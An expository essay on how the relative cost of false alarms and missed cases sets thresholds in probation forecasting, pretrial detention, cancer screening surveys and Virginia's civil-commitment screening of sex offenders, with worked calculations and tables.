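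Seed's arithmetic is right, but it is a stronger argument against the claim that the model applied the officials' ratio than against using the model. Flagging nobody beats flagging these 1,901 people, but flagging a smaller group at higher risk might have been better than either. Seed also described a false alarm as keeping someone in prison unnecessarily, but the department was only deciding whom to supervise more closely. Many people would say that failing to prevent a murder is far more than ten times as bad as supervising someone unnecessarily. Seed also suspected that the ratio was too low. At 100:1, using the model on the new cases would reduce the weighted total of errors by more than a third.

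The department asked for 10:1 both times. The murder forecast acted as if a miss were at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, and the forecast of serious crime probably acted as if a miss were 4 to 8 times as bad. The error-count ratio did not reveal the difference from 10:1 in either case.

### When a flag can mean jail

Berk later used the same method where much more was at stake, in the decision whether to release someone shortly after an arrest. A magistrate makes this decision at a hearing called an arraignment, and a person forecast to be dangerous could be jailed until the next hearing. *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) summarises a study of more than 28,000 arraignments.

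The summary attributes the weighting to "many stakeholders", who consider it far worse to release someone who will commit a brutal attack than to detain someone harmless. The researchers therefore required very strong evidence before forecasting that a person was safe to release. The summary doesn't give the ratio or identify the stakeholders, so a reader can't check whether the model applied their view. The leaders of Philadelphia's probation department were more open, because they put a figure on record that others could dispute.

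About 20% of the people whom magistrates released were arrested for domestic violence again within two years. The researchers estimate that this could fall to as little as 10% if magistrates released only those whom the model rated safe. That would be a large improvement for victims, but the figure measures only missed cases. Magistrates could lower it further by jailing almost everyone, so to judge the trade-off a reader would also need to know how many harmless people the model would keep in jail. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that detention can be destructive for detainees and their families, and mention that local officials were considering programmes that would keep some people out of jail.

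In forecasts of missed court dates, false alarms can instead count for more than misses. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss, which is a cost ratio of 1:2 and implies a threshold of 67%. The researchers call this ratio provisional and "broadly consistent with stakeholder preferences". They add that ordinary logistic regression software would have treated the two errors as equally bad. A ratio that an agency gives for one kind of decision therefore can't be assumed to apply to others.

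### Whether staffing set the number

Staffing limits seem to have shaped Philadelphia's final ratio more than anyone's values did. The department's leaders first asked for ten to one, but there weren't enough officers for the resulting caseload, so the ratio was lowered until the department could handle it. In an interview with the National Institute of Justice, Barnes said the researchers could never have built the model without knowing that the high-risk share couldn't go much above 15% or 18%.

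The later models support this view. When Barnes and Hyatt ran all three models on the 2001 cases, the share rated high risk rose from 12.0% for the first model to 13.5% for the second and 14.9% for the third. The leaders had discovered that they had room for more high-risk cases than they thought, which has no bearing on how bad it is to miss a future robber. Many of the new high-risk forecasts were for people already under high-risk supervision, and just under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day and needed little of an officer's time.

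The cost ratio also depends on how scarce officers' time is. The department wasn't going to get more officers, so time spent on one person was taken from others. Suppose that closely supervising a future serious offender does 10 units of good, and that closely supervising anyone else does 1 unit of harm. With officers to spare, the cost ratio is 10:1 and the threshold is 9.1%. Then suppose that each place in the high-risk division uses up time that would have done 1.2 units of good elsewhere. The net gain from flagging a true case falls to 8.8, and the net harm from a false alarm rises to 2.2. The cost ratio becomes 4:1 and the threshold rises to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind about crime or supervision. If the department's capacity later grows, officers' time becomes less scarce and the threshold should fall.

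This argument is correct in principle, and Wynants and colleagues made the same point about hospital waiting lists. But nobody in Philadelphia seems to have estimated the value of an officer's time. The leaders set a cap, and almost any cap can be justified afterwards by choosing the right value for that time. The argument therefore shows that a lower ratio could have been reasonable, but not that this one was.

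Testing it would require evidence about what supervision achieves. The department ran trials that randomly assigned people to different kinds of supervision. Barnes and Hyatt report that lighter supervision of low-risk people didn't increase their offending. This is good evidence that the department could spend less time on them with little harm, and it may have been able to cut that time further and expand the high-risk division. The trial of high-risk supervision was still running in 2012. If close supervision prevented few serious offences, a miss would matter much less than the leaders had assumed.

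The cap was also partly a choice. After forecasting began, the department handled a 28% larger caseload with 15% fewer staff, mostly by giving less attention to people at low risk. Another department with the same budget might have divided its officers differently and set a different cap.

An agency could avoid much of this confusion by recording both the ratio it would apply if it had enough staff and the number of places it has. If it later hired more officers, it could lower the threshold without asking its leaders again how bad a miss is. Outsiders could also see which people it had left unflagged because they seemed safe and which because it had no places left. Philadelphia's single figure of 2.6 combines the leaders' values, the staffing limit and the accuracy of the model, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

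Barnes told the National Institute of Justice that an agency's leaders, not its statisticians, must choose the balance of errors, because the leaders have to live with the consequences. People on probation and their neighbours have to live with the consequences too, but Barnes and Hyatt don't describe anyone consulting them about the balance.

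## Asking patients, defendants and the public

The leaders of a probation department rarely suffer from either kind of error, but patients, defendants and victims of crime do. Researchers have tried four main ways to learn how these people, or the public, weigh the two errors. They ask for a ratio, offer a choice between two harms or between two tests, or ask whether a person would act at a stated level of risk.

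### Naming a ratio

The most direct question to ask people is how many false positives are as bad as one false negative. An answer of five implies classifying a case as positive when its probability is above 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%.

In a survey experiment on criminal risk assessment, 575 Americans read a short scenario and chose a ratio of false positives to false negatives. The scenarios varied at random in the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process the tool would serve. Respondents generally preferred more false positives than false negatives, but they accepted fewer false positives than the ratios behind existing tools allow. For comparison, Philadelphia's leaders had asked for 10:1. The seriousness of the offence affected the answers, which makes sense because it changes the harm of a false negative. Respondents' skill with numbers also affected the answers,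 which is more worrying because people who feel the same way about the errors should give the same ratio however good they are at arithmetic.

The question can also cause the confusion that arose in Philadelphia, because a person who picks five to one may be describing how often each error should happen rather than how bad it is.

Surveys on Blackstone's ratio usually ask the easier question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, examined national surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that most Americans consider the two errors equally bad, while a sizeable minority consider wrongful acquittals worse. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63% consider the errors equally bad, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and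 independents. In earlier research, college students also seemed largely indifferent, though jurists have historically sided with Blackstone, according to an abstract in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015).

Taken literally, "equally bad" means weighting the two errors 1:1, so a court should convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. It is doubtful that 63% of Americans want that. Differently worded questions also get different answers. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* reports a poll that compared imprisoning 20,000 innocent people with letting 20,000 guilty people go free. In that poll, 64% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 55% of Republicans said imprisoning the innocent was worse. The results divide respondents between the two errors, and the lack of an "equally bad" option probably explains much of the difference from the 63%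 result.

In three experiments with 2,492 people, Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) described laws that ban an act because it tends to accompany another crime. They varied how many innocent people each law would catch and how many guilty people it would miss. Support for a law depended mainly on how many innocent people it would catch. These respondents gave much more weight to protecting the innocent, as Blackstone did, than people who were asked in the abstract which error is worse.

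Mock jurors' abstract answers do predict their verdicts, though. The Wilson Center reports that those who considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, or wrongful acquittals worse, were more likely to convict. In a newer experiment by the same team, a defence lawyer in a burglary trial quoted Blackstone to the jurors, but this didn't sway those inclined to convict.

The same researchers point out that when a court convicts an innocent person of a real crime, the guilty person also goes free. When setting a threshold, this is only a partial reason to treat a wrongful conviction as the worse error, because the threshold depends on the extra harm that the wrong verdict does. The real offender would also be free if the court acquitted the innocent defendant, so a wrongful conviction adds to the danger only if it stops the police from looking further.

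### A day in jail or a burglary

People find it hard to quantify how much worse one error is than another, but they may find it easier to say which of two bad experiences they would prefer. Stevenson and Mayson used such choices in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* to ask how dangerous a defendant must be to justify jail before trial, a method they call relative harm valuation.

In a survey that Megan Stevenson describes in UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and being burgled. If they chose the month in jail, the survey raised it to a year. After a few choices, they stated how much time in jail would be just as bad as the crime. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for a serious assault.

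To turn these answers into a threshold, let J be the harm of a jail stay and A the harm of the crime. Jailing a harmless person does J of harm. Releasing a person who then commits the crime does A, but jailing that person would still have done J, so the extra harm of the miss is only A − J. The general formula gives:

**t = J / (J + A − J) = J / A**

A month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, so a two-week stay is about half as bad. Justifying two weeks of detention therefore requires about a 50% chance that the defendant would otherwise commit a serious assault in that time. The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, which Mayson and Stevenson wrote for a general audience, uses the same example. The table applies the formula to other lengths of stay, counting a month as 30 days.

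| Time in jail | Risk of burglary needed | Risk of robbery needed | Risk of serious assault needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 days | Never justified | 100% | 10% |
| 15 days | Never justified | Never justified | 50% |
| 30 days | Never justified | Never justified | 100% |

Each figure is the risk that the defendant, if released, would commit the crime during the days otherwise spent in jail. For serious assault, the cost ratio is 9:1 for a three-day stay and 1:1 for a fifteen-day stay, although the respondents' view of jail and assault is the same in both rows. An official who asks the public for a ratio between wrongful release and wrongful detention therefore has to say how long the detention lasts.

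Actual risks are far lower. About 2.5% of defendants in the highest risk group of the commercial tool COMPAS are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, so by the median answer it would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Shorter stays wouldn't help, because jailing someone for one day also prevents only about a thirtieth as much crime.

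The factor of 40 is a rough estimate. Police don't make an arrest for every violent crime. If they made one for only one in four, the true risk would be about 10% a month, and detention would do 10 times as much harm as it prevented. The calculation also assumes that each day in jail is equally harmful, but the first few may do the most damage if the detainee loses a job.

The survey also left out murder, rape and domestic violence. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* explains that it makes little sense to ask how long people would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, because nearly everyone would accept a lifetime. This omission could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of the violent offences were murders and the rest were serious assaults. Jailing the top COMPAS group for a month would then break even if a murder were as bad as about 65 years in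 jail, and many people would consider it worse than that. If only one in fifty were murders, the break-even figure would rise to about 163 years.

Another possible weakness is that most people have never been in jail and can only imagine it. It is fairly reassuring that nearly a third of the respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's. To judge whether sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the offence, Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed a similar survey, which asked how much prison time people would endure to avoid being the victim of a crime. They too found a strong aversion to prison. But in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the two pairs of researchers report that Bambauer and Roth found women more willing than men to suffer an attack rather than go to prison, while Stevenson and Mayson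 found no significant difference by gender.

### Whether a defendant's suffering counts in full

The calculation treats a day in jail as equally bad for a defendant and for anyone else. Stevenson and Mayson take this premise from American law, which allows detention before trial only to prevent future harm, not as punishment. Defendants are legally innocent, so the state has no basis for treating their suffering as less important than a victim's. Mayson argued earlier, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), against the common assumption that people facing charges lose the protections everyone else has against preventive detention.

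The best argument against the premise is that many defendants are partly to blame for the risk. If a man has credibly threatened to kill his former partner, it seems unfair to count a day of his freedom as equal to a day of her safety, because he, not she, created the danger. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the state hasn't yet proved that he did anything, and that giving his welfare less weight because he is probably guilty amounts to punishing him before trial. They admit that the intuition is strong and that giving the defendant's welfare full weight seems unjust in some cases, and they don't claim to have resolved the conflict.

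Courts often subtract time served before trial from a later sentence, which is a separate reason to count the harm of detention as smaller. Someone who is detained for 30 days and then serves 30 fewer days of a sentence has lost much less than 30 days of freedom. The adjustment measures each person's suffering more accurately, without treating it as less important. But it can't apply to defendants whom the court acquits or never sentences to jail.

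The dispute matters little for the typical high-risk defendant. At a factor of 40, detention would prevent as much harm as it caused only if a defendant's suffering counted one-fortieth as much as a victim's. Someone who rejected the premise and counted the defendant's suffering half as much would still conclude that detention did 20 times as much harm as it prevented. The premise matters more for someone like the man who made the threat, because a court may have specific evidence that his risk is much higher than 2.5%.

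The survey cannot show whether the public accepts the premise. Stevenson says that she and Mayson asked people to imagine themselves in jail because, if the question had been about a man named George, respondents would have assumed that he had done something bad and cared less about his suffering. This is a good way to measure how bad jail is, but it removes the attitude that a survey would need to measure if the public were to decide how much a defendant's suffering counts. Stevenson and Mayson leave the question of how much it counts to the law.

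Some people reject the comparison because they believe the state should never jail a responsible adult just to prevent a future crime. They would not accept any threshold based on a survey of harms.

### Choosing between tests

Medical researchers often use a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two imaginary tests. One test might catch more cancers but raise more false alarms than the other. The researchers then fit a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much of one feature people would give up for more of another.

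Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked how patients and professionals value true and false positives in CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer and the polyps from which it develops. Both groups cared more about reducing misses than reducing false positives, for polyps as well as cancer, according to the summary in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Buckell, Madyiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, ran discrete-choice experiments with general practitioners and the public in England.

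Researchers also need the base rate to get a cost ratio from such choices. Suppose a patient is just willing to give up 10 percentage points of specificity to gain 10 points of sensitivity. If 1% of 1,000 people have the disease, the trade adds 99 false positives and prevents one miss, which implies a cost ratio of 99:1. If 10% have it, the trade adds 90 false positives and prevents 10 misses, and the ratio is 9:1. A patient who treats a point of sensitivity as worth a point of specificity, without considering how rare the disease is, will therefore seem to give missed cases a very high weight when the disease is rare.

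In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found evidence of this kind of mistake in a laboratory experiment with 207 people and real money. Participants faced a known chance of drawing a black ball, which would cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. Needless protection wastes $5, while going without it when the ball is black costs an extra $15. With this 3:1 cost ratio, a risk-neutral person should buy protection when the chance of a black ball is above 25%. Participants then stated how much they would pay for a warning with known error rates.

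With the money at stake fixed, the value of a warning depends on how common black balls are:

| Chance of a black ball | Value of a perfect warning | Value if 20% of safe draws trigger a false alarm | Value if the warning misses 20% of black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

When black balls are rare, false alarms reduce the value of the warning three times as much as misses do. When half the balls are black, the reverse is true. Participants didn't adjust enough for this. When the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, they overpaid by an average of about 61 cents for warnings that raised false alarms but never missed a black ball. When it was 30% or 50%, they reacted too little to the cost of misses. The researchers conclude that participants probably weren't distinguishing between the two errors.

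Another result supports this explanation. When a warning could give false alarms but never miss, an all-clear meant that the ball was certainly safe. Yet 28% of participants bought protection after such an all-clear, compared with 5% when the warning was perfect. They seem to have treated a warning that gave false alarms as if it could also miss.

Patients may have reasons for fearing a missed cancer that drawing balls for money doesn't capture. But the participants reacted too little to false alarms when the event to be detected was rare, and most diseases doctors screen for are rare. Some of the apparent tolerance for false alarms in screening surveys may therefore come from how people read percentages. Researchers could reduce the problem by describing results in numbers of people, such as 99 false alarms for one extra cancer found, and checking whether respondents still make the same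 choice.

Estimates for mammography depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites a finding that women would accept 500 false positives to detect one additional cancer. This weights a missed cancer 500 times as heavily as a false positive and implies a decision threshold of 0.2%. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports a European discrete-choice experiment with 1,018 women, in which over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% probability of detecting cancer. Among 1,000 women, that is nearly 200 false positives for 30 cancers, or between six and seven per cancer.

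The two results can both be true. A woman who accepts seven false positives for each cancer found might also have accepted 500, so her answer gives only a lower limit on the ratio she would accept. A clinic that mistook this limit for her actual ratio would set a threshold of about 13%, far above the 0.2% that a ratio of 500 implies. Both figures also depend on what women believe an extra detection achieves. Finding a cancer early is worth many more false alarms if it saves a life than if treatment would have worked just as well later.

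*Stated Preference for Cancer Screening*, a review of studies from 1990 to 2013, notes that some experiments make people choose between two tests, while others also let them choose no test. Experiments without that option can't identify people who would turn down both tests.

### Saying yes or no at a stated risk

Another method asks about the threshold instead of the ratio. Researchers describe a patient's symptoms, state the chance that they mean cancer, and ask whether the respondent would want a test. If a person says no at 1% and yes at 3%, their threshold is between the two, which implies that they consider a missed cancer about 32 to 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test. British guidelines recommend referral for suspected cancer at 3%, also the upper end of the 1% to 3% range in this example.

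In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016) showed such descriptions, known as vignettes, to people in the waiting rooms of British general practices. The vignettes covered bowel, lung and pancreatic cancer, and each gave the symptoms, the likelihood of cancer and details of the test. Respondents first said whether they would have the test if a doctor offered it. The researchers also asked about their willingness to pay.

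Vignettes spare people from comparing error rates, but agreeing to a test doesn't prove that they weighed the harm of a false alarm. In the Australian interviews reported in *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, worry about cancer made patients want tests even for low-risk symptoms, and few were concerned about the risks of the tests. Many preferred an early scan to watching and waiting. People who would accept a test at any cancer risk above zero may be seeking reassurance more than judging that a missed cancer is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm.

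People can also say yes to a test in a survey without spending the time or money it would take in practice. The Australian patients said that waiting times, travel and out-of-pocket costs affected their real decisions. Asking people how much they would pay makes them consider some of this, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one who wants the test just as much. Stevenson and Mayson avoided asking about money for this reason. A large offer may also reflect a mistaken belief about what a test can do. Ugarov and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of Americans preferred a free full-body CT scan to $1,000 in cash, although doctors don't recommend such scans for healthy people.

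A health service has to consider burdens on others that a patient can reasonably ignore, such as a longer queue for a scanner. It may therefore need a higher threshold than its patients would choose, even if their answers perfectly reflected their own preferences.

### When one number has to serve many people

The harm of a false positive differs greatly from person to person. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had received one. For 7 of them, or about 5%, it was the worst thing they had ever experienced. Most considered it one of many minor stresses, and 98% would attend another screening. Eighteen months later, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose mammograms had been clear. Of the 30 who had a biopsy, 8 still had breast pain.

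An average hides these differences, and its value depends on whether researchers average the ratios or the thresholds. Suppose half of a group consider a missed case 4 times as bad as a false alarm and want a threshold of 20%, while the other half consider it 49 times as bad and want 2%. Averaging the ratios gives 26.5:1 and a threshold of 3.6%. Averaging the thresholds gives 11%, equivalent to a ratio of about 8:1. Nobody in the group wants either threshold, and a patient with a 5% risk would get the test under the first but not the second. A median doesn't solve the problem, because in an evenly split group it could be anywhere between the two views.

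In medicine, doctors can often avoid this problem by explaining the risk and letting the patient decide, since the same patient usually bears both the harm of a miss and most of the harm of a false alarm. Surveys are then most useful for setting a starting point and showing how widely patients differ.

Courts can't do the same, because the defendant bears the harm of a false alarm and the victim bears the harm of a miss, and each would choose a very different threshold. *Choosing Freedom* also raises the question of whether policy should reflect differences between groups. If women really dread prison more than men do, relative to being attacked, a threshold based on each group's preferences would release women at risk levels that would send men to jail. Many people would object to that even if the survey were perfectly accurate.

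## Thresholds written into law and justice policy

When defendants and victims would choose different thresholds, a legislature can set one by law. From 2006 to 2018, Virginia's statute on sex offenders specified both a scoring tool and the score that led to further review.

The statute governs civil commitment, which lets the state confine a man after his prison sentence ends. A court must find that he is a "sexually violent predator", meaning that a mental abnormality or personality disorder makes his behaviour hard to control and further sexual violence likely. The court then either releases him under supervision or sends him to a secure treatment facility, where he may stay for life.

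Before releasing a man, the corrections department screens him using his file. If it flags him, a psychologist or psychiatrist evaluates him, a committee makes a recommendation, and the attorney general decides whether to go to court. A false alarm at the screening stage leads to an evaluation and perhaps a trial, but does not by itself confine him. A man whom the department doesn't flag goes free without further review.

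### What a score of five meant

The state's first tool, the RRASOR, had four items: previous sex offences, age at release, the victim's gender and the victim's relationship to the offender. The law required a score of four or more. In 2005, the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Sex Offenders in Virginia* recommended switching to the Static-99, which adds six items, such as convictions for non-sexual violence and whether any victim was a stranger. The commission proposed a threshold of four out of twelve. Legislators set it at five, but at four for some offences against children under 13.

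The legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), later examined the results in *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012). They found that 5% to 7% of the men screened each year had met the old threshold, while 22% to 26% met the new one. Commitments rose from about 10 a year to about 57. Legislators had also expanded the list of qualifying crimes from four to 28, but this explained little of the growth.

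The stated reason for the switch was that the Static-99 was designed to predict violent sex offences. JLARC infers from the budget forecasts that legislators also wanted more men to be eligible. The statute did not specify how heavily to weigh a missed case against a false alarm, but a ratio can be calculated from the published risk estimates. The table gives the estimated chance of a new offence within five years under the original Static-99, the Static-99 with updated estimates, and the Static-99R, a revision that gives more weight to age.

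| Score | Original Static-99 | Updated Static-99 | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| 4 | 26% | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 32% | 17% | 11% |
| 6 | 39% | 22% | 15% |
| 7 | – | 28% | 19% |
| 8 | – | 35% | 24% |
| 9 | – | 43% | 30% |

For most offences, the law flagged men who scored five but not men who scored four. Its threshold was therefore between 26% and 32% by the original estimates, which gives a cost ratio between 2.1:1 and 2.8:1. By the updated estimates, the threshold was between 13% and 17%, and the ratio between 4.9:1 and 6.7:1. The implied ratio more than doubled, although the statute, the scoring items and the men's records stayed the same.

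These ratios apply only to the decision to evaluate someone, where a much higher ratio might be reasonable than for confinement. The estimates also miss unreported offences, so the true risks are higher and the true ratios lower. But legislators who chose five because they believed it meant a risk of about one in three had a threshold that meant something quite different by 2009.

### The auditors' evidence

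JLARC argued that writing the tool and the cutoff score into law caused both false alarms and misses. Its main example of a miss is a prisoner who had offended against a child and told a counsellor he feared he couldn't control himself if released. The Static-99 has no item for stated intentions, so this didn't affect his score. He scored three, below the cutoff of five, and the state had to let him go. A second example is a serial rapist whose crimes over ten years counted as a single conviction because one court had sentenced him for all of them. He would also have scored below five, but he was serving four life sentences and was unlikely to leave prison.

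One official estimated that the state released three to five such high-risk men a year. In 2009, a man who scored four after molesting a child qualified for review only if the file documented bodily injury. In a presentation that year, *Sexually Violent Predators Act and Static-99 Screening*, Madsen (2009), a member of the department's screening unit, counted 32 men released over three years because of this condition, 11 of whom had significant risk factors. One had 15 convictions for aggravated sexual battery against boys aged six to ten. Dropping the condition would have added only nine or ten evaluations a year, and legislators later dropped it. This is good evidence that the rule was badly designed, but neither Madsen nor JLARC reports whether the released men offended again.

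The evidence on false alarms is more systematic. After newer, lower estimates came out, Virginia used the original Static-99 to refer at least 275 men. One of the tool's developers called the original estimates "a fluke in the data". JLARC calculated that 224 of the 275 men, or 81%, would have fallen below a comparable threshold on the newer versions. The state had already committed 30 of the 224, and JLARC expected it to commit about 25 more.

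The 224 weren't necessarily harmless. The evaluators who interviewed them judged nearly half to be predators, perhaps because of disorders that the tool doesn't measure. But the evaluators weren't a very reliable check, since the share of men they judged to be predators ranged from 28% for one evaluator to 75% for another.

A third argument, JLARC's conclusion that scores of four and five barely differ, is weaker. JLARC cites a 2007 study which found that an individual's risk could be anywhere from 4% to 92% with a score of five, and from 3% to 91% with a score of four. But a threshold rule needs only the average risk among men with the same score, unless someone knows more about a particular man. The prisoner's admission to his counsellor was such knowledge, so the better objection is that the law made officials ignore it.

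The law was also less rigid than officials believed. It allowed "a similar score on a comparable, scientifically validated instrument", and JLARC thought this let the agencies switch tools. The agencies replied that the Static-99R was neither comparable nor sufficiently validated. Their cautious reading of the statute therefore caused some of the delay.

### Two tools and one prisoner

A trial judge had already read the same wording more generously in *Commonwealth v. Squire*. Frankie Lee Squire went to prison for rape in 1994. In 2004 he scored one on the RRASOR, below the threshold of four, and the state released him without review. Two years later a court convicted him of attempted breaking and entering and sent him back to prison for part of his suspended rape sentence. This time the department used the Static-99, on which he scored at least five, and the attorney general asked a court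 to commit him.

Squire argued that the state was applying the new test retroactively and that the two tools weren't comparable. Judge W. Allan Sharrett rejected both arguments and let the case go to trial. He reasoned that legislators had only stated a preference when they named a tool. He also found that the Static-99, which contains all four RRASOR items, "could not possibly be more comparable". He attributed the different result to a more accurate test and to Squire's conduct.

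The tools do overlap, as the judge said, but tools with similar items can have very different thresholds. The switch roughly quadrupled the share of men flagged, so many men would have passed the old screening and failed the new one without doing anything in between. Squire had committed a new crime, though not a sexual one, and the ruling doesn't separate the effect of that crime from the effect of the new threshold. Sharrett also held that these tools aren't the kind of scientific evidence whose reliability a court must establish before admitting it.

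A single item could decide whether a man reached the threshold. Midpage's *Commonwealth v. Giddens* (2018) summarises a case in which a prisoner with a score of five said he had once lived with a partner for two years, which would have lowered his score to four. The trial court dismissed the state's petition because the state hadn't proved the score correct. The Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the dismissal because a 2007 amendment requires the prisoner to show gross negligence or wilful misconduct in the screening. A man wrongly scored above the threshold therefore had little remedy, even though officials felt bound by the threshold when they wanted to review a man below it.

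### From a score to a protocol

Legislators loosened the rule in two steps. From January 2013, the corrections director could refer a man below the threshold if his record showed aggravating circumstances. The Code of Virginia's *Database of prisoners convicted of sexually violent offenses* (2015) let the director exclude a man above the threshold only if illness had left him no threat to the public. The director's discretion therefore mostly favored flagging more men.

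Meanwhile, the Virginia Department of Corrections tested two possible replacements on past cases. Its *Report on the Development of Sexually Violent Predator Protocols for Initial Screening* (2012) describes how two small teams, without knowing the outcomes, reviewed a random sample of men who had scored four or more. Under Protocol A, a team considered every case. Under Protocol B, it considered only those in which other facts seemed to make the score misleading, such as a stated intention to reoffend or many years in the community without an offence.

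| | Men referred | Found by a court to be predators | Not found to be predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| Protocol A | 35 | 19 | 16 |
| Protocol B | 27 | 17 | 10 |

The department recommended Protocol B for its efficiency and its ability to pick out high-risk cases. Compared with the statute, B avoided 13 false alarms but missed 3 men whom courts had found to be predators, so it is better only if a miss is less than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with Protocol A, it avoided 6 false alarms and missed 2 predators, so it is better only if a miss is less than 3 times as bad. The sample is small, and the teams would also have evaluated some men released under the statute, on whom no court had ruled. Even so, choosing between the protocols required judging how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the department's recommendation doesn't include that judgment.

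In 2018, a bill removed both the tool and the score from the statute. It passed the House of Delegates 99 to 0, according to VPAP's *Sexually violent predators; evidence-based assessment protocol* (2018). The current Code of Virginia requires only an "evidence-based assessment protocol" that the heads of two agencies approve. Since July 2018, that protocol has combined the Static-99R with aggravating and mitigating factors.

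One of the two agencies, the Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services (DBHDS), publishes the results every year. The table combines figures from DBHDS's *Sexually Violent Predator Screening Protocol Report 2019* (2019) with later ones from DBHDS (2024, 2026). It leaves out 2018, when most releases still followed screening under the old rules.

| | Released 2013–2017 | Released 2019–2024 |
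|---|---|---|
| Men screened | 2,498 | 2,691 |
| Referred for evaluation | 528 (21%) | 215 (8%) |
| Found by a court to be predators | 261 | 145 |
| Predators as a share of those referred | 49% | 67% |
| Predators as a share of those screened | 10.4% | 5.4% |

Referrals fell far below the rate of about 15% that JLARC's auditors had predicted, which was close to the rates in California and Minnesota. The positive predictive value rose from 49% to 67%. This measure usually rises when a system flags fewer people, and it leaves out the men who were never referred. DBHDS nevertheless treats the rise as evidence that the protocol identifies dangerous men more accurately.

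The last row of the table is more worrying. Before the change, DBHDS (2018) predicted that referrals would fall slightly and that the number of men courts found to be predators would not change. That number then fell from 49 among men released in 2018 to 24 among those released in 2019. DBHDS (2022) attributes the decline to longer sentences, which meant fewer eligible men left prison. This can't be the main reason, because the number of men screened fell by only 6% between those years, while the share of screened men found to be predators fell from 9.9% to 5.2%.

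If the men were equally dangerous in both periods and the courts' findings were correct, the new protocol would avoid 81 false alarms and miss 51 more predators for every 1,000 men screened. That is about 1.6 false alarms avoided for each additional miss, so the new protocol would be an improvement only for someone who considered a miss less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

This calculation probably makes the protocol look worse than it is. Longer sentences may mean men are older and less dangerous when they leave, and some of the earlier findings may have been mistakes, as JLARC's 224 cases suggest. The best way to find out would be to follow the men the department no longer refers and count how many commit new sexual offences, but the annual reports don't include that count.

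### Quotas, risk bands and local tables

When Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s, legislators asked its sentencing commission to develop a risk tool for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and to see whether it could divert 25% of them from prison or jail to alternatives such as closely supervised probation. The commission set the qualifying score with that goal in mind. The stated grounds were the 25% goal and "due regard for public safety", not a cost ratio. The commission's members include judges chosen by the chief justice (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, *2005 Annual Report*, 2005). An evaluation for the National Institute of Justice (2002) drew on case files and interviews with probation officers and judges at six pilot sites.

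A quota fixes the share of people on each side of the threshold but lets the risk at the threshold change. Suppose a state diverts the lowest-risk quarter of offenders from jail, and the riskiest of them has a 12% chance of reoffending. Jailing everyone above that level implies that a miss is about 7 times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. If offenders become less dangerous and the figure falls to 6%, the same quota implies that a miss is about 16 times as bad. The state would then be jailing people it would once have diverted, even though nobody had decided to be stricter.

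The First Step Act of 2018 required the US attorney general to sort federal prisoners into four bands, from minimum to high risk, but it didn't specify how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Prisoners in the two lowest bands can use credits from programmes and work to leave prison earlier. Congress left the Justice Department to set the scores that separate the bands. The department built a tool called PATTERN and justified its cutoffs by the reoffending rates of past prisoners.

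The department published PATTERN in 2019, changed its items in 2020, and later corrected scoring errors and moved the boundaries between bands, partly to reduce racial disparities. None of this needed a vote in Congress, so the department avoided the long delay Virginia had with the Static-99. But moving a boundary changes how soon many people can leave prison, and an agency that can correct a threshold quickly can also change the balance of errors with little public debate.

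The Public Safety Assessment, which a philanthropic foundation developed for pretrial release decisions, separates prediction from policy more clearly. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to produce separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. Local officials then draw up a table, based on local law, resources and policy, that turns each combination of scores into recommended conditions, such as phone reminders or regular meetings with an officer. They don't have to specify the relative weight of false alarms and missed cases.

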